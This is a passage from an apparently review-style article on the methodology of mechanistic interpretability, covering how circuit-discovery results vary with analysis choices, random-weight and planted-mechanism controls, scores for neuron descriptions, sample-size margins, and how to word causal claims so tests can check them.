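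Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this remainder to the resampling, since it disappears under zero ablation. That argument is weak for the three largest models, because under zero ablation the added edges raised their accuracy by less than half a point on any band, too little for an advantage to show. Under mean ablation, which leaves the models working better, the advantage in those three models was larger than under resampling (4.8 to 6.9 points), though too variable to be statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible. The tests would also miss a difference in where along the prompt the model uses an edge, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together.

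### The same task with different methods

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale held the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (IOI) fixed and crossed seven analysis choices: the quantity the discovery program tries to preserve, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold for choosing a circuit's size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation, so a reviewer would have trouble objecting to any of them.

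Mahale wanted to know whether two auditors using the same tool would file compatible statements, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale therefore used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate it and how many components it involves, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse".

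One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 settings. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The remaining 7,561 produced a claim. If $n_c$ settings give claim $c$ and there are $N$ settings in all, the chance that two different settings give different claims is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

and it came to 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of settings, and "late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5%.

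No single choice accounted for all of the disagreement. Holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced it the most, to 59.4%. Holding any other choice fixed left it above 70%, and the random seed made almost no difference.

The rule for discarding settings affects these figures. It rejected 78% of the settings that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, and 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. Settings that used comprehensiveness therefore make up 52% of the remaining pool instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the rule in advance and reports the imbalance, but another reasonable rule would have left a different pool and given a figure other than 73.2%.

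### Are vaguer claims safer?

Mahale also wrote each claim at three levels of detail. For someone who oversees the system, the coarsest claim names only the dominant layers (early, middle or late), the next adds the size of the circuit, and the finest adds which part of the prompt matters most. For someone affected by the system's decisions, the claims start with the part of the prompt that matters most.

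Disagreement is bound to fall here because the coarser claims come from merging finer ones, which can only turn disagreements into agreements. The maximum possible disagreement also depends on the number of possible claims, $k$. Disagreement is greatest when the settings are spread evenly over all $k$ claims, in which case two settings agree about one time in $k$. The maximum is therefore $1-1/k$, and each disagreement figure is more informative when compared with its own maximum.

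| Reader and detail | Possible claims | Pairs that differ | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer, fine | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% | 84% |
| Overseer, medium | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% | 82% |
| Overseer, coarse | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 86% |
| Affected person, fine | 8 | 67.4% | 87.5% | 77% |
| Affected person, medium | 4 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 88% |
| Affected person, coarse | 2 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 79% |

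Going from twelve possible overseer claims to three cuts disagreement from 76.8% to 57.3%, but nearly all of that drop comes from having fewer ways to disagree. Disagreement as a share of the ceiling rises slightly. Even the two-way claim for affected persons would fail Mahale's loosest standard for a filing, which requires 80% of settings to give the same claim, because its most common version reached 73%.

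Coarsening helped so little because the coarse overseer claim drops the circuit's size but keeps its layers, and the settings split mainly between early layers (47.9%) and late layers (43.6%), with 8.5% giving middle layers. A vaguer claim is safer when it leaves out a detail on which analysts disagree, while leaving out other details only makes it less informative.

A coarser comparison can also look stable for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple formal proofs, some with most of their weights held at zero, and compared the circuits they extracted. Groups of connections overlapped little between models, sometimes barely more than chance, while the ten top-scoring attention heads overlapped much more. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule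 broke the ties. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the overlap between heads fell sharply, which showed that much of the apparent agreement came from the fixed rule.

### Circuit size and the random baseline

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. The random circuits' claims differed less often, in 67.7% of pairs against 73.2% for the discovered circuits, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small and so always produces the same claim. When only circuits of equal size were compared, 27.5% of discovered pairs disagreed, against 42.3% of random pairs, so the discovery methods do find something about the model.

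However, the 27.5% figure understates the disagreement. Over a third of the settings gave circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the whole graph. These circuits all yielded the same claim, but so did random circuits of the same sizes, so their agreement is uninformative. If we leave them out and recompute from Mahale's counts, circuits of equal size, now at most 2,000 edges, disagree in about 45% of pairs, compared with about 70% for random circuits. This seems the fairest summary of how much the choice of method matters. Discovery does clearly better than chance, but two analysts who choose the same circuit size in this range would still make different claims nearly half the time.

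Circuit size also explains part of the apparent contradiction between the two leading claims. All the circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the claim "early layers, distributed", while "late layers, sparse" describes small circuits. Mahale calls the claims contradictory, but both could be true of different circuits, since a model's ten most influential edges could lie in its late layers while most of a 10,000-edge circuit lies in the early ones. The real contradictions are between claims about circuits of the same size.

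The low structural overlap needs the same correction for differences in circuit size. The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its edges. But a ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of only 0.1%, and pairs of those two sizes make up 18% of all pairs.

All of this concerns one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

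### Interchangeable or not?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are interchangeable, while Mahale concludes that those in the IOI study are not. Much of the difference comes from what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave one program new inputs and used ACDC with the same ablation, metric and threshold for every circuit in a model, so each circuit had to pass the same test. Mahale changed the test. As the compiled transformer showed, a different ablation can amount to a different task, and there is no reason to expect circuits for different tasks to be interchangeable.

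The circuits also differed in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose thresholds that kept most of each model's accuracy, and in the four larger models every circuit retained at least 80% of it. A third of Mahale's settings produced circuits of ten edges. Accuracy was 51% for the smallest circuits, about chance for a choice between two names, and 95% for the largest. Two circuits that can't do the task are bound to differ, so the difference between them is little evidence of how the model does it.

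Mahale's main evidence against interchangeability is the circuits' low Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two circuits are right and wrong on exactly the same examples and 0 when they match only as often as chance would produce. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but that is close to what chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including for the largest and most accurate circuits, so poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement.

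Kappa doesn't distinguish the two studies, though. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of examples by chance, so kappa depends on whether their few errors coincide, and in both studies they mostly didn't. The copying circuits succeed about equally often but mostly fail on different examples. Similarly, the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its wrong ones. Whether circuits that differ in this way count as "the same mechanism" depends on whether the claim is meant to cover the model's errors.

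Neither study varied the method while holding every circuit to a high standard of accuracy. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, comes close to doing this. They searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. Very different circuits can therefore both do the task well, as they can in toy networks.

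The two circuits in GPT-2 may not be independent mechanisms. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the larger circuit's edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

Changing word frequency leaves the copying task the same, but other changes to the inputs may not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of one task can work poorly on each other's prompts, and treats this as evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for some examples of the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. Two circuits with low overlap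 could reflect one mechanism or two, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts helps distinguish these cases.

### Repeatable circuits

Some of the variation comes from the last step of the search, when a program keeps or drops each edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability to importance scores that vary from one input to the next. When the scores are averaged over a limited set of prompts and then subjected to a cutoff, small fluctuations produce different graphs. The copying circuits fit this account. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG, a separate measure of importance. Most edges found in only one band fell outside the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while most edges common to all bands ranked well inside it.

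Researchers can make circuits more repeatable by averaging better or by running the search several times. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents CEAP, a modified version of EAP-IG whose circuits change less when the prompts are resampled and are about as faithful as EAP-IG's. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under a range of settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes, so they aren't probabilities that an edge is part of the mechanism. In image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between runs with different random seeds, even for the least stable image classes.

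High repeatability rules out an accident of the sample as the explanation for a circuit, but it does not rule out other explanations. For example, a program that always breaks ties the same way will return the same circuit each time, even if a hundred other circuits would have passed the same test.

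## How can researchers measure how fine a test is?

To measure how well a test separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to calibrate it on cases where they already know what the result should be. Repeating an analysis doesn't measure this. They can run the test on a network built around a known mechanism or on one that has learned nothing, or they can add errors to a correct description and see whether its score falls. They also need to know how much of a score could be sampling noise.

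### Networks with a planted mechanism

Researchers can write an algorithm in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and use a tool called Tracr to compile it into transformer weights. They then know the circuit exactly, but the network looks little like a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own space, whereas features in trained networks often overlap.

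Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a more realistic set of 86 small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they made the same interchange swaps in the algorithm and the network, and penalized any difference between their outputs.

That isn't quite enough. Suppose the algorithm is $3x+2$, one component computes it, and two other components add $x$ and $-x$ to the output, which cancel. Every answer is right, and every swap in the assigned component has the predicted effect. But swapping one of the other two changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped values in components outside the circuit and penalized any resulting change.

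They compared circuit-finding programs on 16 of these networks. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), an older method that learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons had not settled which of the two was better. EAP did poorly, but its refinement, EAP-IG, was a strong rival to ACDC.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. Most of the models have no planted circuit. The first of its two tracks tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The best methods were those that estimate each part's effect and those that learn which parts to keep. The second track tests how well methods find a variable from a proposed algorithm inside a hidden vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and features from sparse autoencoders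 (SAEs) did no better than plain neurons.

A benchmark can count correctly recovered connections only when the model's circuit is known. For other models, the circuit track described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve. A method scores high if it finds small circuits that reproduce the model's output, but the model may not use those circuits.

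The variable track checks whether intervening on the proposed variable changes the behavior as expected. Entries to the 2025 shared task improved substantially on this track by using non-linear maps. That may be real progress, but given Sutter and colleagues' results with random weights, researchers need to run the same entries on an untrained model before treating the higher scores as evidence of better localization.

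### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after that study and recommends an equivalent check for neural networks.

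The check compares a result with a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing of interest is going on. Here the null hypothesis is that a network with random weights would score just as well. The researcher builds $B$ such networks with the same architecture, runs the whole analysis on each, and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If the trained network scores 80% and 4 of 99 random networks reach 80% or more, then $p$ is 5/100, or 0.05. A small $p$ means that scores this high are rare without training. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

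Comparing a probe's results with those from a randomly initialized model can change the conclusion. In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialized copies. Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and they still accounted for about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the embeddings, although by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would credit the layers with geographic information that was already in the token embeddings.

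The choice of null also determines what the comparison tests. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the layers tests whether the trained layers added anything. A partly trained copy can show when in training the result appeared.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature based on text that activated it. The language model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

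In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Overly generous scoring alone doesn't explain this, because the scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent vector.

The features differed in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In random networks, a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A description such as "the word *river*" can be accurate for a feature in a random network, because even random layers turn the same word into similar activations. So a good score is evidence that a description fits a feature, but it doesn't support the finer claim that the model learned the feature in training. Heap and colleagues don't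 conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

Beating a random network is still a weak test of an interpretation. Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 interpretations that all fitted one trained XOR network perfectly, and showing that training matters wouldn't help researchers choose between them.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A description of a neuron in a trained network can be only partly right. "Animals" covers everything that activates a neuron for pets, but it also covers animals that don't activate it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether common scores detect this kind of error. Their example is a neuron that responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

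| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", and precision gives it the same score as "dog" or "cat". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either, and it gives the correct description, "pet", the highest score.

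The general version of the test changes the labels that record whether each input fits the description. Oikarinen and colleagues started from the best description of a neuron and randomly deleted half of its positive labels, making the description too narrow. Separately, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, making the description too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both cases, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept exactly.

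Only 5 of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Two more were borderline. The failures fall into groups:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Missed descriptions that were too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC (area under the ROC curve), correlation on a sample weighted toward strong activations |
| Missed descriptions that were too narrow | Precision, difference in mean activation, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC |
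| Missed both | Accuracy, rank correlation |

Recall is the most worrying case because researchers measure it in what may be the most common check of a description, which is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. In the experiments, adding false labels never lowered the recall score.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of 100,000 inputs, and a description covers those 100 plus another 100 by mistake. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the description is still right about the other 99,900 inputs. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so a score that ignores rarity is a poor fit for them.

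A good scoring method can fail on a poorly chosen sample. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues used all the inputs, but it failed when they drew half the sample from the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, as some well-known work on language models does. That sample contains too few of the inputs that would show that a description is too broad.

They also measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. These scores only measure how well a description matches what activates a neuron, so even when a description scores perfectly, testing a claim about the neuron's effect on the output requires interventions.

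### How many prompts are enough?

A test may also be too coarse because it uses too few prompts. Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 95 of 100 prompts, for a score of 0.95. If the prompts are independent draws from some larger population, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around the score for any measure between 0 and 1:

$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

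Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The margin is about 0.14 with 100 prompts and about 0.04 with 1,000. By this bound, 100 prompts can't separate a circuit that is 95% faithful from one that is 97% faithful. Their confidence intervals would stop overlapping only at about 18,400 prompts each. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for the most variable scores possible, but 100 prompts would be too few even with a sharper bound. For 95 successes in 100 prompts, the standard exact interval is about 0.89 to 0.98, which includes 0.97.

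The formula also requires the researcher to fix $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the score every ten prompts and stops as soon as it looks good has many opportunities to stop on a score that is high by chance. Asiaee gives margins that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ for size $n$. These shares add up to $\delta$, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most 5%. The resulting margins are wider, about 0.26 at 100 prompts and 0.09 at 1,000.

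A more efficient version uses betting. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the gambler reaches $20. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches $20 quickly for wrong values of $m$.

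Asiaee tried both versions on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's score was the share of the lost logit difference that patching its heads restored, clipped to between 0 and 1. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the Hoeffding version and 0.005 with the betting version. To show that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the difference, the Hoeffding version needed 1,875 prompts and the betting version needed 102.

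But the three Name Movers alone scored 0.964, against 0.972 for all 13 heads, and even their betting intervals overlap slightly. Running both circuits on the same prompts and analyzing the differences in score could separate them with less data. Even then, such a small difference would be weak evidence that the other ten heads belong to the mechanism. The cutoff at 1 also hides any prompt on which a circuit overshoots the model, and Miller and colleagues found that circuits can overshoot by enormous amounts.

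Searching over many components also widens the margin. A researcher who scores all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best one should divide the 5% error probability across all 144, which raises the fixed-sample margin at 1,000 prompts from 0.043 to 0.066.

Collecting more data under one intervention also doesn't show what would happen under another. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee kept half of one layer's 512 neurons, chosen for how much their activations varied. The reduced network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. Likewise, the margin for a thousand sentences from 15 templates doesn't apply to other kinds of sentences.

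### From small networks to large ones

Researchers can run random-network controls and calculate margins on the model they want to explain. Planted mechanisms require an artificial network, so a test's results on them may not carry over to that model. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

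InterpBench's version of the IOI network has 6 layers of 4 heads, compared with 12 layers of 12 in GPT-2 small. Each InterpBench network does only one task, so it has too few features for them to overlap. Training also penalizes any influence from outside the circuit, which should leave little room for backup heads. Ablation is therefore likely to look more reliable in these networks than in GPT-2 small, where backup heads hide the effect of removing the Name Movers.

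Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their networks are realistic. On 11 tasks, they removed the components that ACDC rejected and compared the resulting accuracy with that of ordinarily trained transformers. Their networks tracked the ordinary ones more closely than Tracr's did. The ordinary transformers were doing the same simple tasks, though, so the evidence doesn't extend to large language models.

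Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took known or published circuits and swapped some components for others to make many circuits of equal size. They then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. The table shows how often the worse of two edited circuits had the higher score.

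| Replacement values used for the score | Four tasks in pretrained language models | Ten InterpBench networks |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 4–8% of pairs | 1–16% |
| Average | 6–25% | 1–22% |
| Zero | 19–53% | 8–70% |

The same weakness appears in both kinds of network, and zero ablation is the least reliable in both, so the planted networks are useful for warning researchers of a problem. They are much less useful for predicting its size, because the error rates vary widely from task to task. Among circuits that discovery programs produced for the four language-model tasks, the error rate under resampling was higher, at 13% to 24% depending on the program.

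These rates need careful interpretation because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which favors resampling in the comparison. They also judged circuits by agreement with the model's answers (or, for one task, by whether the answer was valid), so a circuit can score better without being closer to the real mechanism. The errors also vary widely in size. In several cells of their results, the average loss is 0.33 percentage points, which is the smallest possible difference on a task with one answer per prompt, given 100 test prompts and three donors for each. But under zero ablation, the preferred circuit on a task about comparing years was typically 26 points worse.

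A planted network is therefore better for ruling out a test than for validating one. If a method can't find a circuit in a small network that has no backups and only one job, researchers need a good reason to expect it to do better in a large one. A success shows only that the method can work under favorable conditions. Failure on Tracr's networks is weaker evidence against a method, because they are so unusual that it might fail on them for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

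Researchers can narrow the gap by planting known structure in a larger model. Bayat Makou and colleagues' control with two known rules used small transformers, but Shih and colleagues trained a known state rule into a model with 7 billion parameters. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a way to plant a circuit in a known location. The method adds small trainable modules to an existing model and lets examples of one chosen behavior update only a reserved set of units in those modules. Any circuit for that behavior should then lie inside the reserved set, which researchers can check by ablating the set. They still don't know which reserved units produce the behavior, and some may suppress it. Such a model can therefore calibrate a test of where a mechanism is, but not a test of which units it consists of.

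## How should claims be worded so that tests can check them?

Once researchers know how much detail a test can resolve, they can limit the claim to that level of detail. To judge whether the claim matches the test, readers also need to know the assumptions that connect the measurement to the claim, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. Two such assumptions for activation patching are that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't open a pathway that is normally dormant.

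Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' work on IOI and two of Anthropic's papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). None had a section setting out the assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two kept them separate, and both were written mainly to criticize a method. Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification." For example, a different circuit might be just as faithful.

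Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and a single person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. At least one code is also hard to defend. The audit records no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and found some. Lin and Liu list circuit completeness as one of the assumptions for patching.

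In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and a few details such as the venue. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, but this means little because abstracts don't contain such sections. The coders agreed moderately on what kind of claim each abstract made (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56) and poorly on whether it disclosed assumptions (0.26). Depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions. Another coder later coded the same records and agreed with the earlier codes on disclosure barely more than chance would predict (0.08).

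Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a further sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. They may be right, but a vague coding rubric would produce the same disagreement. The difference between methods is more suggestive, though the numbers are small. On the stricter count, all six SAE papers made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think that published failures of patching, such as the one Makelov and colleagues found, have made its users more careful.

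### What to report

Lin and Liu take econometrics as their model. Economists argue about causal claims constantly, but a paper in the field states early on which assumptions its claim needs, so critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu would ask interpretability researchers for five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
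3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if key assumptions failed.

They expect some people to object that authors would fill such a section with boilerplate. They answer that reviewers should look for real falsifiers, which makes the fourth item the important one. A statement of which result would have refuted the paper's own claim is harder to copy from another paper than a list of assumptions.

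Joshi and colleagues first ask for an estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. They also ask for the intervention class, meaning the changes to the network that the claim is about, and for the equivalence class of rival explanations that the evidence does not rule out.

A researcher might claim, based on a steering vector $v$, that a model "has a refusal variable". The experiment adds $\alpha v$ at one layer, and its estimand is the refusal rate as a function of the strength $\alpha$. The intervention class contains only multiples of $v$. The equivalence class contains every account of refusal consistent with the measured effect, including accounts in which $v$ mixes refusal with two or three other things. Joshi and colleagues say that calling $v$ a variable in the model's computation requires different evidence, showing that the effect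 carries over to other kinds of prompts, is specific to a limited subspace, and ideally combines in the expected way with the rest of the computation.

Kadu and colleagues offer a checklist for patching alone, much of which covers decisions to make before looking at any readout. Researchers should say which kinds of mechanism they are considering and how they will summarize each component's output. They should record both the scores and the internal states that their interventions reach. When they compare two sets of interventions, the patches should cover the same range. Anyone who reuses a head's measured effect after another head has changed should run the four-point contrast, state the margin in advance, and repeat the run to measure rounding noise. If a comparison group doesn't rise above the noise, the result is "unresolved", not "no difference".

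The checklist also includes choosing units of analysis that match how the data were generated. Three prompts from one template are not three independent pieces of evidence, so Kadu and colleagues summarized their replication by template. They also disclosed two other registered hypotheses that failed, and they give the status of every claim in the paper.

A paper could satisfy one of these proposals but not another. An author who follows Lin and Liu might list assumptions for a claim so vague that no number corresponds to it. Naming an estimand prevents that, but it doesn't show whether the experiment reached the states where rival accounts differ. Kadu and colleagues' records are meant to show this, but they can only distinguish between mechanisms in the class the analyst considered.

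The equivalence class is the most useful item on these lists and the hardest to supply, because nobody can list every rival account of a language model's behavior. But researchers can usually name two or three serious ones and say whether the experiment can distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends treating an explanation as an estimated parameter, testing it against explicit alternatives, and reporting the uncertainty.

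Claims can also be graded by how well the evidence supports them. *Verdicts*, a page of the unsigned online Mechanistic Validity framework, describes five grades, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". It has separate labels for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that the evidence can't distinguish from a rival. The weakest kind of evidence sets the grade, so excellent causal experiments can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Each verdict also includes the claim's scope and what the claim would need to reach the next grade. The page puts most published circuits, including the original IOI work, in the second-lowest grade, where removing the components does more harm than removing random ones. Because the grades measure how well a claim is supported, not how detailed it is, they work better for single claims than for whole circuits. For example, "Head 9.9 matters"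 and "the model runs this procedure" come from the same paper but deserve different grades.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

The table shows the most detailed claim that each intervention supports without further controls, assuming a suitable readout and enough prompts. Patching has two rows because patching a component's whole output and patching one direction within it leave different alternative explanations possible.

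| Intervention | Finest claim it supports | Rivals left open | Control that allows a finer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, with random components for comparison | On these prompts, replacing these components' output with this value lowers the readout by this amount, and doing so to random components does not | The components supply a constant; only some of them matter; another set would do as well; a backup hides part of the effect | Replacement values from prompts that differ in one kind of content; removal of subsets and combinations |
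| Patching a component's whole output | Giving the component its value from this other prompt breaks or restores the behavior by this amount | The effect takes another route; it changes when other components change | Path patching; patching two components together |
| Patching one direction | Giving the direction its value from another prompt changes the output as the proposed variable would | The patch opens a dormant route; the direction carries other information too; a flexible search did the work | Following the signal through an unpatched run; swaps that leave the variable unchanged; the same search on a network with random weights |
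| Steering | Adding this vector at this layer and strength changes the readout by this amount | Many other vectors do the same; the vector only pushes toward an answer; the model never reaches such activations by itself | Vectors of equal length built for other tasks; the same vector at natural size; a change in the operation that follows |

Researchers usually favor verbs that go beyond the second column. "Stores", "encodes" and "represents" are claims about content, which neither ablation nor steering establishes alone. "Mediates" implies that an effect takes a particular route. "Controls" is fair for steering if the sentence names the output being measured, because a vector can control multiple-choice answers but have little effect on free text.

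Lin and Liu point out that if ablating a component has no effect, the information may be spread over many components. A null result therefore supports the claim "we found no effect of removing this neuron" but not "the model doesn't use this neuron."

### Rewriting one claim

Many readers would accept this as a fair summary of Wang and colleagues' findings about part of the IOI circuit: *The S-Inhibition heads tell the Name Movers where the repeated name is, and that is how GPT-2 small avoids it.* "Tell" implies that the S-Inhibition heads pass information to the Name Movers, "where" implies that this information is the name's position, and "that is how" rules out every other route. The summary doesn't specify the prompts or the size of the effect.

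The first step is to replace the story with the intervention and its result. *On prompts from 15 templates, replacing the S-Inhibition heads' contribution to the Name Movers' queries with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names makes the Name Movers attend less to the right name and lowers the logit difference.* The experiment could have contradicted this claim, because attention might not have changed. The new wording drops the unsupported "that is how", but it also drops any mention of position, which was the interesting part.

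The second step is to restore the claim's content as a comparison. *Inverting the position of the repeated name in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs lowers the logit difference by about 4.6, and inverting its identity lowers it by about 2.0.* (These figures are twice the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' formula, 2.31 and 0.99, because inversion changes each variable from 1 to −1.) If the heads passed on only the name's identity, inverting the position should have no effect. This wording also makes "position" more precise. It now means whatever differs between the original prompts and the inverted ones, regardless of how the network measures it.

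That version is accurate, but it reports an experiment that has already happened, so no new test can prove it wrong unless the original measurements were faulty. Step three turns it into a prediction with pass marks:

*In GPT-2 small, on IOI prompts from templates that Wang and colleagues did not use,*

- *replacing the S-Inhibition heads' contribution to the Name Movers' queries lowers their attention to the right name;*
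- *inverting position in those heads' outputs lowers the logit difference at least 1.5 times as much as inverting identity;*
- *inverting position in the outputs of four other heads from the same layers has less than a quarter of that effect.*

The 1.5 and the quarter are examples. The researcher can choose other values, but should do so before running the test. New prompts are especially important for the comparison with other heads, because Wang and colleagues selected the S-Inhibition heads for their large effect on the original prompts.

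The final version describes effects and inputs in more detail than the opening sentence does, and it no longer claims uniqueness. Its parts can also fail separately. If identity turned out to matter more than position on the new templates, the claim about content would be wrong, but the claim about the Name Movers' attention would still stand. It would be unclear whether the same result counted against the opening sentence.

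### Hypotheses and findings

Careful wording has a drawback, because a bold claim gives other researchers something to try to disprove. If Wang and colleagues had reported only that 26 heads recover 87% of a logit difference, nobody would have had a reason to look for sets of heads that break the circuit. They set completeness as a standard, and they learned more from searching for counterexamples than from the faithfulness score. *Verdicts* makes the general point that disconfirming a claim narrows the range of possible mechanisms.

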